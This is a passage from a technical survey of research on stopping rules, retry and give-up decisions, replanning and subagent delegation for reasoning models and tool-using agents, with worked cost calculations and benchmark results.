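where *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest values it can take, *c* sets how steeply it climbs, and *s* sets where in the budget it climbs fastest. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, *l* = 0, *u* = 0.9, *c* = 0.001 and *s* = 0.5, the model needs a confidence of about 4% to continue after 2,000 tokens, 45% after 5,000 and 86% after 8,000. A model that is 30% confident may therefore go on at 2,000 tokens but has to stop by 5,000.

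The lower threshold is a proxy for expected gain. Using it assumes that a model still unsure late in its budget probably won't find the answer, so the rule will stop a model that was about to find it suddenly. When choosing the threshold, Wang and colleagues use recorded traces to check how often the model would have had the right answer at later points, and penalise the rule accordingly. During a live run, however, the rule uses only the confidence so far.

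They tested the value of the lower threshold by mixing questions that Qwen3-8B could solve with questions it couldn't. With three solvable questions for every unsolvable one, the upper threshold alone captured most of the savings. With equal numbers, or three unsolvable questions for every solvable one, many traces never reached the upper threshold and ran to the limit. Adding the lower threshold then saved tokens at similar accuracy, mostly by ending traces on unsolvable questions. *Compute When Worth It*, a 2025 abstract describing the same two-threshold approach, reports savings of up to 52% on AIME problems with accuracy close to that of full reasoning.

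Both versions set their thresholds with distribution-free risk control, which makes no assumption about how confidence relates to accuracy. It needs only a sample of questions with known answers, drawn from the same source as the questions to come. A rule can do well on a small sample by luck, so the method includes a safety margin. In the form Dong and colleagues use, a single rule tested on 250 questions passes a 5% limit only if it loses at most 6 of them, or 2.4%. Wang and colleagues found that without such a correction, thresholds chosen on 50 questions often exceeded the limit on new ones.

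The guarantee doesn't carry over to different questions. Dong and colleagues applied stopping rules calibrated on one benchmark to another and found that 18 of 44 combinations exceeded the 5% limit. Recalibrating on the new benchmark fixed this every time. An agent whose next task may be unlike its last has no obvious sample to calibrate on.

A complicated stopping rule can meet an error limit and still save few more tokens than a simple one. Across the 15 combinations, Dong and colleagues' classifier saved 22.7% of tokens on average, compared with 20.5% for a fixed limit that met the same standard. The classifier saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the fixed limit for the Qwen3 models on free-form mathematics, but did worse on MMLU-Pro. These figures assume that the provider can pause a trace and resume it without charging to reread it. On the same mathematics problems, the classifier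 lost its advantage once rereading a token cost between 3% and 8% as much as writing one. Asking for provisional answers less often raised that break-even price, but also reduced the classifier's possible savings.

### Leaving the decision to a second model

*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model with 4 billion parameters to decide whether and how reasoning should continue. This model reads the reasoning trace as text, so it needs no access to hidden states. At the end of each paragraph of the trace, it either lets the reasoning model continue or instructs it to be more concise, skip to the necessary steps, or conclude.

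This controller learned by trial and error on complete runs. A wrong answer scores −1, however short it is. A right answer scores 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for being short compared with the other right answers to the same problem. If three attempts succeed in 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, they score 1.5, 1.25 and 1. The controller therefore gains nothing by stopping the reasoning early if the model then answers wrongly, even when the problem is hopeless.

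The controller never produces an estimate of what more reasoning is worth. But its training takes later steps into account, because its reward depends on the outcome of the whole run. The shortest right answer gets the full bonus whether it saves 100 tokens or 10,000, so the reward is not equivalent to a penalty for each token.

The controller cut tokens by 47% on four mathematics and science benchmarks when used with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model it was trained on, and average accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.0%. It cut tokens by 54% on Qwen3-14B without further training and raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.1%. With a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it cut tokens by 46% and accuracy stayed about the same. Some of the gains come from only a few problems, since one problem on a year's AIME is worth 3.3 percentage points. The token counts also exclude the controller's own computation,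 though Wen and colleagues report that total response time fell substantially on the same amount of GPU memory.

Much larger models did worse than the small trained controller in the same role, so being good at solving problems evidently doesn't make a model good at judging when another model should stop. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 50% of the 2024 AIME problems without a controller and 56.7% with the trained one. It solved only 30% with GPT-5.6-Luna choosing the actions, and 36% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Several of the large models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, often chose to hurry the reasoning model on difficult problems. The small controller had the same fault before training, when it chose "be more concise" 87% of the time on the hardest problems in another benchmark. After training, it let the reasoning continue 77% of the time.

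The result also depends on how heavily the reward favours short answers. When Wen and colleagues raised the maximum bonus from 0.5 to 1, the controller cut tokens further on all five benchmarks they checked, but accuracy on the AIME problems fell to 30.7%.

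## When should a tool-using agent submit, retry or give up?

A tool-using agent should submit its best result once further work is unlikely to improve it enough to be worthwhile. If it has nothing worth submitting, it should retry only while another attempt seems worthwhile given its failures so far, and otherwise give up. In experiments from 2026, rules based on these ideas cut token use by about 15% to 73%, mostly with small losses of quality. The rules work best when the agent can see a reliable score as it works, which many real tasks don't provide.

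### Learning from failure

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task is worth 10 points and each attempt carries a penalty of 0.5 points. An agent that always estimates its chance of success at 30% values every attempt at 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, six times the penalty. Failures don't change this estimate, so the agent never gives up, even after 20 attempts, when the penalties add up to the full 10 points.

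Another agent doesn't know its chance of success and starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* failures, it estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed at 1/(*n* + 2). Another attempt is worth making as long as

10/(*n* + 2) > 0.5

which stops being true at *n* = 18, so this agent quits after 18 failures. Looking further ahead wouldn't change that, because the problem is monotone: each failure lowers the estimate, and a success ends the task. By its own beliefs, the agent has a 95% chance of succeeding before it quits, and it expects to make 3.5 attempts on average.

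Both agents weigh benefit against cost correctly. The first one loops only because it doesn't learn from failure.

How soon an agent should quit depends on how confident it is in its first estimate of its chance of success. If it gives its initial estimate of 30% as much weight as ten earlier attempts, three of them successful, its estimate after *n* failures is 3/(10 + *n*), and it quits after 50. If it instead believes that half of such tasks are impossible and that each attempt at the others has a 30% chance of success, it quits after five. It is certain to fail five times in a row on an impossible task and has a 17% chance of doing so on a possible one, so five failures lower the probability that the task is possible from 50% to 14%. The next attempt is then worth 0.43 points, too little to justify trying again. The second belief is probably more accurate for a coding agent, given how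 much models spend on tasks that none of them can solve.

These figures assume that the attempts are alike and independent. If an agent repeats a failed command on an unchanged system, it will almost certainly fail again, but if each error message narrows down the cause, the chance of success may rise with every failure. An agent should therefore count failures of the same approach together, and partly reset its estimate of the chance of success when it tries a different one. Trying approaches one at a time, rather than in parallel, also lets the agent use each failure to decide what to do next.

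### One score to stop at

An attempt often produces something the agent can improve. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) studies a model that writes code, receives a score *x* from 0 to 1 from a testing program, and rewrites the code. Stopping gives a reward of β*x*, where β is the value of a perfect score. Another round subtracts *c* from the reward and produces a new version, and the program keeps whichever version scores higher.

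With at most *N* rounds, the value of holding score *x* after *k* rounds is

*V*ₖ(*x*) = max { β*x*, −*c* + E[*V*ₖ₊₁(*x′*)] }

where *x′* is the best score after the next round. After the last round the agent has to stop, so its value there is β*x*. This is a Bellman equation, which a program can solve backwards from the last round, like the tables for monitoring an anytime algorithm.

The solution could in principle be complicated, with a different standard for each round. An agent with nine rounds left might hold out for a better score than one with a single round left. Hammar and colleagues prove that one fixed threshold is enough under two conditions:

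- *Monotonicity*: with the same luck, a higher score now never leads to a lower score after the next round.
- *Diminishing returns*: the higher the score, the less the next round adds.

The proof starts from diminishing returns, which make the advantage of continuing over stopping shrink as the score rises. Each round therefore has a threshold score at or above which the agent should stop. The threshold can't rise as rounds run out, because an agent with fewer rounds left has fewer options. It can't fall either, because the program keeps the best version, so the score never drops. Together with diminishing returns, this makes the problem monotone, so an agent at the threshold only has to compare stopping now with running one more round, and the result doesn't depend on how many rounds remain.

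The threshold is therefore the score at which the expected gain from one more round, β × E[*x′* − *x*], equals *c*. This is the myopic rule, and it gives the agent a fixed standard like the house seller's $290,000. For example, suppose each round costs 1 cent and closes 30% of the gap to a perfect score on average. The agent should stop at 0.67 if a perfect score is worth 10 cents, and at 0.97 if it is worth $1.

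Hammar and colleagues tested the rule on EffiBench, a set of programming problems. Code that fails the tests scores 0, and code that passes scores higher the less time and memory it uses. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini for ten rounds each on 50 problems. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose steadily by 0.25 to 1 cent per round. They fitted a curve to these results and found the best threshold for each model by simulation, which took seconds. They then applied these thresholds to 50 other problems.

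The threshold rule had the highest average net value for all three models at each of four values of β. It beat stopping after a fixed number of rounds, from one to six, and an adaptive rule that chooses among eleven thresholds while running. The best fixed number depended on β. It was low when quality was worth little and higher when quality was worth a lot, so if a developer picks one number for all users, it will be wrong for many of them.

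The method needs to save the best version, because otherwise the score could fall back below the threshold and the proof would fail. It also needs a reliable score, because more rounds give a bad version more chances to score well, as with the test that passes 20% of wrong patches. Finally, it assumes that every round uses the same amount of compute, which was roughly true here but isn't in an agent loop that rereads a growing history.

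A less obvious weakness is that the next score depends only on the current best one. If failing code scores 0, an agent that has failed nine times is in the same state as one that has failed once, so the threshold rule treats them identically. If its code keeps failing, the agent behaves like the one that never revises its 30% and stops only at the limit of ten rounds. To give up sensibly, it would need to include its record of failures in the state.

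### Predicting the remaining gain

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GainCtrl*, do use the record of the run. Their agent can make up to 15 attempts at a task, each from a fresh start, and returns the best result. At set checkpoints during each attempt, a small program estimates

*g*(*h*, *r*) = E[max(*Y* − *r*, 0) | *h*]

Here *h* is the visible history of the attempt, *r* is the agent's best score so far, and *Y* is the score it could get by continuing. Gains can't be negative because the agent can discard a worse result.

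Suppose an attempt has a 20% chance of ending with a score of 1 and an 80% chance of ending with 0.3. If the agent has no result yet, the expected gain is 0.44. If it already has a result that scores 0.6, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The attempt is going equally well in both cases, but finishing it is worth much less in the second.

The estimate comes from an ensemble of 128 decision trees that Zhao and colleagues trained on complete recorded runs. Its inputs are the text of the task and the agent's actions, and measures such as how often the agent has repeated itself and how long it has gone without progress. It doesn't use the language model's hidden states or token probabilities, so it also works with closed models. Each check takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. One version measures the gain over the current attempt's score alone. A second version, which also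 counts the best result from earlier attempts, generally used fewer tokens for the same quality.

An attempt ends when the predicted gain is no higher than a threshold. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold by replaying recorded runs on 200 validation tasks with each of 42 candidate values. They rejected any value that lost more than a chosen share of quality, such as 2%, at any limit from 1 to 15 attempts. They then chose the remaining value that used the fewest tokens. A user therefore chooses an acceptable loss of quality instead of a price per token.

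The rule ignores how much work the gain would take. If the predicted gains are equal, it treats an attempt two steps from success the same as one twenty steps away. To correct this, an agent would have to forecast the remaining work, which agents do badly.

The tests covered three simulated environments. Agents carry out science experiments in ScienceWorld, do household chores in ALFWorld, and find and buy products in WebShop. The table shows the tokens saved compared with running every attempt to the end, with a 2% loss allowance and up to 15 attempts. The share of quality kept is in parentheses.

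| Environment | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 49% (96.1%) | 38% (98.3%) | 45% (97.7%) |
| ALFWorld | 73% (97.1%) | 65% (97.5%) | 51% (98.8%) |
| WebShop | 37% (95.5%) | 38% (97.6%) | 68% (98.3%) |

The savings are large, but in six of the nine cases the loss on new tasks exceeded the 2% allowed in validation. That 2% is a target and does not include the safety margin that risk-control methods add.

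Zhao and colleagues tested the controller on recorded attempts instead of running the agents again. They cut attempts short at the checkpoints, moved on to the next recorded attempt, and averaged over 60 orders. That is a fair simulation if the agent doesn't know about the controller and every attempt starts from the same clean state. It is a poor guide to agents that carry lessons from one attempt to the next, or whose failed attempts leave emails sent and files changed. The savings also exclude resetting the environment and count cached tokens in full, so savings in money could be quite different. The predictor learned from about 900 to 2,200 training tasks in the same environment, with three recorded attempts at each. Trained on one attempt per task, it still saved 22% to 65%, but someone with a single unusual project has no such records.

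### Putting a price on each continuation

Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FORC*, estimate a similar gain for reasoning traces and subtract an explicit price. A small program attached to the model forecasts ψ(*t*), the chance of a right answer after *t* more tokens. If the best answer so far has an expected reward of *R* and each token costs λ, then continuing for *t* tokens is worth

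ψ(*t*) × (1 − *R*) − λ*t*

The rule comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's Pandora's box problem of 1979. Someone faces several closed boxes, each with an uncertain prize and a fee for opening it, and may keep only the best prize found. Each box gets an index, the value of a prize already in hand at which opening the box would just break even. The person opens boxes from the highest index to the lowest, and stops once the best prize found is at least as good as every remaining index. For a reasoning trace, the index is the maximum of 1 − λ*t*/ψ(*t*) over *t*.

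Suppose each token lowers the score by 0.00005 points. Another 500 tokens would lower it by 0.025 and have only a 2% chance of producing a right answer, so they aren't worth generating on their own. But 4,000 tokens would lower it by 0.2 and raise the chance to 60%, which gives an index of 1 − 0.2/0.6 = 0.67. The model should continue unless it already has an answer that is at least 67% likely to be right. The program compares many values of *t*, so it avoids the myopic rule's mistake.

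On four sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B used 26% fewer tokens with the rule than with fixed cutoffs, at the same accuracy, and 21% fewer than with a confidence-based method. The same index can be used to choose between several models, or between extending a trace and starting a new one. But Zabounidis and colleagues report that the forecaster is sometimes overconfident, so sampling continues when it should stop. They tested it only on reasoning without tools. A tool-using agent would also have to forecast the results of tests and searches, and account for the time spent waiting for them.

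### Predicting failure instead

Predicting whether a run will fail is simpler. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) does this to save battery power on laptops that run agents locally. At one fixed step, the program predicts the run's outcome from the model's least confident tokens, the length of each step and the overlap between neighbouring steps.

Pham and colleagues tested predicting which runs would fail and stopping them early, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The model solved 94 of them, and an average failed run used about twice as much energy as a successful one. Stopping likely failures at step 5 reduced the wasted energy by 18% to 19% and lost less than 5% of the successes. Stopping more aggressively can increase the waste, because stopping a run that would have succeeded wastes the energy it has already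 used. With a much smaller model on web questions, the predictions were no better than guesses. No coding run succeeded after step 60 of the 100 allowed, so a fixed limit of 60 steps would have saved energy without losing any fixes. The researchers therefore left the later steps out of their reported savings.

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, a small language model that reads the issue and the agent's last eight steps. Its training data were the final outcomes of runs and the number of failing tests that each intermediate patch had fixed. When set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, the monitor saved 20.4% of the tokens Qwen3.6-27B used, compared with 12.5% for a version of AgentStop adapted to check at every step and 11.4% for a rule based only on the number of steps. The same monitor saved 16.0% on Gemini 3 Flash without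 further training.

The monitor stopped 13.4% of the Qwen runs, and about a quarter of those would have succeeded. For every 100 tasks, it lost about three fixes and saved as many tokens as 20 average runs use. Stopping these runs is worthwhile only if a fix is worth less than the cost of about six runs. If a run costs $1, few users would give up a working fix to save $6.

A failure predictor can also be right most of the time and still lead to bad decisions, because it doesn't account for how much a success is worth. Suppose that of ten runs that look alike, nine will fail and one will earn 5 points, and finishing each run deducts 0.1 points. Predicting that every run will fail is right 90% of the time, but finishing all ten gains 4 points. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), which is about how many tools an agent should acquire for a task, proves a general version of this. The best classifier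 stops when stopping now is worth, on average, at least as much as stopping at the best later moment, rather than whenever stopping is usually right. Even this standard leans towards continuing, since an agent that continues won't always recognise the best later moment to stop.

Zhao and colleagues compared their gain predictor with a version of the Fail-Fast monitor. Across the nine combinations of model and environment, the gain predictor used 6% to 68% fewer tokens than the monitor to reach the same quality. The monitor was at some disadvantage because it counted partial success as failure and lacked the gain predictor's training on test progress and its restarts. When both methods had the same limit on lost quality, the gain predictor kept most of its lead at limits of 1% and 2%, but results were mixed at 10%.

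### Stopping in order to start again

Stopping a run is more useful if the agent then tries again. In the second half of their method, Wang and colleagues restart the agent with an empty conversation and offer it the stopped run's code changes as a patch, which it can inspect, apply or ignore. They chose a patch over a written summary because summaries tended to lead the agent to repeat the same faulty reasoning.

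For restarts, the monitor was set to stop up to 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. When the restarted agent had the changes saved from the stopped run, Qwen3.6-27B solved 71.8% of the issues instead of 66.6%, using 43.8% more tokens. Restarting from scratch after the same alarms used 18.2% more tokens and raised the success rate by only 0.2 points. The saved changes helped most after false alarms, when the monitor had stopped a run that would have succeeded. Of these runs, 27.5% failed after a restart from scratch, but only 8.8% failed when the agent had the earlier changes.

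Each extra fix used as many tokens as about eight average runs. Together with the figures for stopping alone, this gives a rough guide for this model at these settings. If a fix is worth less than the tokens used by about six average runs, it is better to stop likely failures without restarting. If it is worth between about six and eight runs, it is better to let the runs finish. Above about eight, it is better to stop likely failures and restart.

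Correcting an agent in the middle of a run is riskier. Wang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 advise the agent as it worked. The advice raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4%, but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found the same pattern across several models and benchmarks. Intervention consistently hurt agents that usually succeed, and added about one to three percentage points to the success rates of agents that usually fail. The results depended less on how accurately the critic predicted failure than on how the agent reacted to correction.

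### Searching again or answering

An agent that answers questions from documents has to choose at each step between searching again, breaking the question into parts and answering. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, give each option a score:

score = max(progress + structure − budget penalty, 0) / budget needed

Progress is an estimate of how much the step would help. The structure term reflects signs such as an unresolved link between two facts or repetitive searches. The penalty lowers the score for further searching when the budget is tight. The agent takes the option with the highest score, subject to safeguards against answering too early.

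Fang and colleagues call this a value of information, but they say it isn't a Bayesian one. Their program adds up visible features with fixed weights, without calculating what a search might reveal or how that would change the answer. Dividing by the budget does have a basis in the theory, because under a hard limit the real loss from a search is the later search it rules out.

The tests used four sets of questions that require combining several facts, with tight budgets ranging from one search and 100 output tokens to three searches and 500 tokens. With Qwen3-32B, the method came first or tied for first in 9 of the 16 combinations of question set and budget. It beat *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026), the budget-aware tree search it builds on, in 15 of the 16. The method helped most when the budget was small, and its results with the larger Qwen3.5-122B were mixed.

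The budget penalty mattered most. Without it, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, fell from 0.52 to 0.38 at the second-highest budget, below the original tree search's 0.41. A larger budget didn't always help. On one question set, F1 was 0.60 with two searches and 300 tokens but 0.56 with three searches and 500 tokens, probably because the extra searches misled the agent.

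*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach the model this skill. The agent sees how many searches it has left and learns to answer accurately within that limit. It can still reason after its last search. Only searches count toward the budget, because each costs far more than the equivalent amount of reasoning and the documents they return make up most of the tokens.

### How often to replan

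On a long task, an agent also has to decide when to replace its plan. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2025) defines the benefit of replanning as the expected future reward under the new plan minus that under the old one. It weighs this benefit against the tokens used, the delay, and the instability caused by changing plans. Instability increases the more often the agent replans and the worse its plans are. Replanning can therefore do harm even when it takes no tokens or time, because the agent follows the new plan without checking that it is better than the old one.

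Researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a maze-like network that the agent could see only in part. Different versions of the agent made a new plan at every step, at fixed intervals such as every second, fourth or eighth step, or never. An intermediate interval worked best in both environments. Planning before every action, which the widely used ReAct prompting method does in effect, used more tokens and gave worse results.

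An agent that replans at a fixed interval ignores what has happened since its last plan. A new plan is worth more after a surprise, or when the situation has moved far from what the old plan assumed. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose when to replan. It first imitated 1,024 games in which the larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, then learned by trial and error with a penalty for the tokens in each plan. It needed fewer games to learn than a version trained without plans, and it reached difficult goals more consistently. Training rewarded it for replanning when the benefit was high, though it never calculates that benefit. These models are old, and because both games pause while the agent thinks, the experiments don't show how often to replan when delay matters.

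### Ways of giving up

An agent that can't finish a task should sometimes ask the user for help and sometimes decline. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (Unlu, 2026) distinguishes three situations, using a table of quarterly sales as an example. If a user asks for second-quarter revenue and the table lists both gross and net, the agent should ask which one the user means. If the user wants a figure changed but the agent has no access to the spreadsheet, it should request access. If the user wants fourth-quarter revenue, but the table ends with the third quarter and the user allows no other source or follow-up question, the agent should decline. Asking is worthwhile in the first two cases because a reply could make the task possible.

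By default, the model Unlu tested went ahead with 10 of 24 tasks that it couldn't complete as given. When the prompt listed the possible responses, it went ahead with only 2 and chose the right response for 22. When it also had to give its confidence as a number, it went ahead with none, but chose the right response for only 14. A low probability of success is a reason not to proceed, but it doesn't determine what the agent should do instead. The test was small, and the model answered in a session that also contained the correct labels, so the improvement may be much smaller in normal use.

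Asking for help also uses resources, if only the helper's time. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) compares the options by their expected loss. Suppose a wrong answer loses 10 points, asking loses 2, and the helper is right 90% of the time. Asking then loses 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 points on average. An agent that has to finish now should ask if it is less than 70% confident in its own answer. If it still has time, the option value of waiting may justify working a little longer first.

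These decisions depend on the agent noticing when something is wrong. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models on 263 pairs of similar tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one that it should hold back from. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models' accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on the tasks they should carry out. All 17 models succeeded on 36% of those tasks, but on only 9% of the others. An agent that doesn't recognise a blocked task will overestimate its chances at first, and it can correct that estimate only through failed attempts.

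## When is another subagent worth its cost?

Another subagent is worth starting if it will probably improve the final result by more than it costs, given what the agents already running are likely to achieve. It can help by making another attempt at the same task or by taking over part of it. An extra attempt adds little if it would fail on the same tasks as the others, and handing over a part works badly when the rest of the task depends on its details. In tests from 2026, most models delegated more often on tasks that suited delegation, but they also started many unnecessary subagents.

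### Several attempts at once

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a task is worth 10 points and an orchestrator can start several subagents at the same moment. Each solves the task with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and costs 0.5 points. The orchestrator can recognise a right answer, and a second right answer adds nothing. The *k*th subagent therefore matters only if the other *k* − 1 all fail, and its marginal value is

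10 × 0.3 × 0.7^(*k*−1) − 0.5

This is 2.5 points for the first subagent, barely above zero for the sixth and negative for the seventh. The orchestrator should start six, which together have an 88% chance of success and a net value of 5.8 points. If it tried subagents one at a time and stopped at the first success, the net value would be 8.3. Starting six at once therefore makes sense only if getting the answer sooner is worth at least 2.5 points.

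Now suppose that no subagent can solve half of these tasks, and that each subagent solves any task in the other half with probability 0.6. A single subagent still has a success rate of 0.3, but the *k*th now adds 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4^(*k*−1) points before its cost is subtracted.

| Subagent | Points added if failures are independent | Points added if half the tasks are impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.00 | 3.00 |
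| 2nd | 2.10 | 1.20 |
| 3rd | 1.47 | 0.48 |
| 4th | 1.03 | 0.19 |
| 5th | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 6th | 0.504 | 0.03 |
| 7th | 0.35 | 0.01 |

Only two subagents are worth starting, for a net value of 3.2 points. An orchestrator that assumed independence would start six, for a net value of 2.0 points.

A developer who knows only that a subagent succeeds 30% of the time can't tell these cases apart. Running subagents in pairs would help, because both fail on 49% of tasks in the independent case and on 58% in the other, a correlation of 0.43. But even that doesn't settle how many to start. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses a simple model in which all the agents share one outcome with probability ρ and otherwise fail independently. If each fails with probability *p* and one success is enough, the chance that all *n* fail is

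ρ*p* + (1 − ρ)*p*^*n*

With *p* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.43, the second subagent again adds 1.2 points, but the third adds 0.84 and the fourth 0.59, so it is worth starting four subagents instead of two. The correlation between pairs determines how much the second subagent adds, but the gain from later ones depends on how often the whole group fails together.

*The Six Sigma Agent* recommends making failures less alike by using models from different companies or sampling at different temperatures. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) suggests having a subagent review code without seeing the conversation that produced it. This reviewer won't pick up a mistaken assumption from the conversation, though it may still share the underlying model's weaknesses.

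The orchestrator could also spend the same tokens letting one agent think longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) compares the error rates at which the two approaches level off. Suppose each attempt fails 20% of the time and ρ is 0.3. The failure rate then can't drop below 0.3 × 20% = 6%, however many attempts the orchestrator makes. If a single agent's failure rate levels off at 10%, enough parallel attempts will beat it. If it levels off at 4%, letting one agent think longer is better, given a large enough budget.

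### Briefing, waiting and merging

So far we have subtracted a flat 0.5 points for each subagent. But starting one also creates work for the orchestrator, which has to write instructions, wait for the result, read it and combine it with the others.

The subagent also has to read its own standing instructions, including the tool descriptions. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, measured these at about 12,800 tokens for Claude Code and 11,400 for Codex. At Fable 5.2's prices, reading 12,800 tokens costs about 10 cents, or a quarter of a cent if the provider has already cached them.

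Suppose that briefing and merging add 0.2 points to the cost of each subagent in the independent case. The orchestrator should then start five. Now suppose also that each subagent is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 30 minutes, and that the orchestrator waits for all of them and loses 0.1 points per minute of delay. The slowest of four takes 26 minutes on average, and the slowest of five takes almost 27. This raises the total cost of the fifth subagent to 0.77 points, which is more than the 0.72 it adds, so the orchestrator should start only four.

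Merging can also fail. If the orchestrator picks a right answer only 80% of the time, every value in the table falls by a fifth. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies the judge as a bottleneck for parallel attempts, because the system was less accurate than it would have been with a perfect choice among the attempts. Of the 104 failures the paper classifies, 64 were reasoning or calculation errors, and only 5 came from agents duplicating each other's work.

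### Splitting a task

A subagent that takes over part of a task can pay for itself even if it doesn't make success more likely. Rereading 119,000 tokens of history, the median in the coding sessions described earlier, costs an orchestrator about 2.4 cents per step. Handing a side task to a subagent costs one such step plus the loading of the subagent's 12,800 tokens, which then cost about a quarter of a cent per step to reread. Not counting the instructions the orchestrator has to write, the subagent is cheaper if the side task takes at least six steps.

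*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes which parts of a run can be separated. It represents the run as a graph of steps. A later step depends on an earlier one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would noticeably lower the expected result of the later action. A bridge edge is a dependency whose removal splits the graph into two unconnected pieces. For example, an agent might read ten files to find out which date format a project uses, then edit other files. The editing needs only the format from that search, so a subagent could do the search and report one line.

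Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting a run at a bridge edge never increases the total context its steps carry. In a single run, every step after the bridge carries everything that came before. After the split, those steps carry only the one result they need from before the bridge, which they would have carried anyway. Suppose a run has 20 steps that each add 1,000 tokens. A single agent rereads 190,000 tokens. Two agents with ten steps each reread 45,000 apiece, and the second also rereads the 1,000-token result from the first at each of its ten steps, which brings the total to 100,000.

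The lemma assumes that someone knows the whole run in advance and that every step contributes to a later one, which isn't true of an agent going in circles. It also leaves out compaction and the tokens needed to start each agent. To estimate the possible savings on real benchmark runs, Park and colleagues had a model label which earlier steps each step depended on, then priced the runs as if every independent subtask had its own context. The estimated savings were 2% for runs with fewer than 25,000 tokens of context and 30% for those with more than 100,000.

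Splitting the work can also raise or lower accuracy. It shortens each agent's context, which makes mistakes less likely, but a summary passed from one agent to the next can leave out something important. Anchan and Sen model both effects. A step that fails with probability ε has a loss of −log(1 − ε), so losses add up across steps, and each handoff adds its own loss. In their running example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The loss per step is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for each token of context, and a handoff adds 0.02. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400 and a summary takes 300.

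With these numbers, one agent has a 92% chance of completing 6 transactions without a mistake, and two agents handling 3 each have a 91% chance. For 20 transactions, one agent's chance is 57%, while four agents handling 5 each have a 71% chance. Splitting the work improves the odds once it prevents more mistakes than the handoffs introduce.

Anchan and Sen chose those numbers for illustration, but they also ran a real version of the task with one model. They measured how its accuracy fell as the context grew and how much each handoff lost, and predicted that five-step agents would start to do better at about 10 transactions. The split system did do better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test fewer than 20 transactions, so the crossover point is unconfirmed.

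The model helps explain why researchers disagree about using several agents. Proofs that a single agent is at least as good as several assume that it uses a long context as effectively as a short one. If that were true, passing a summary between agents could only lose information.

### Which tasks benefit

Yuan and colleagues compared their method, SAIGE, with a single agent and with three general methods for dividing work among agents (TDAG, DynTaskMAS and Graph-of-Agents). SAIGE starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge edge, and lets agents look up one another's results when they need them. All the methods used the same agent program, with at most four agents, and subagents couldn't start their own subagents. The table shows scores out of 100, with the range of the three general methods in one column.

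| Tasks | Model | Single agent | General methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line (Terminal Bench 2.1) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| Building a code repository (NL2Repo) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports (Deep Research Bench II) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
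| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks (AgentIF-OneDay) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

On the command-line and repository tasks, all three general methods scored below the single agent with both models, and their agents more often got stuck waiting for one another. Delegation usually helped on research and everyday tasks, though Graph-of-Agents also scored below the single agent on research with both models. A single agent's typical failure on these tasks was to stop before finishing. Yuan and colleagues examined the runs and found few bridge edges in the coding tasks and more in the others.

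SAIGE did better than the single agent on research, but it also cost more. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it read 2% fewer tokens but wrote almost three times as many, and written tokens are priced much higher than read ones.

Adding agents didn't reliably help. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the everyday tasks, SAIGE's score rose from 62.5 with at most two agents to 71.8 with four, then fell to 64.0 with six. On research, going from four agents to six more than doubled the tokens read and lowered the score from 55.2 to 53.7. Letting subagents start their own subagents also lowered the everyday score. With four agents, it fell from 71.8 at one level to 66.4 at two and 63.2 at three. The everyday tasks had 2.8 bridge edges on average, which would divide a task into about four pieces. That is consistent with four agents scoring best, but one set of tasks is weak evidence for a rule.

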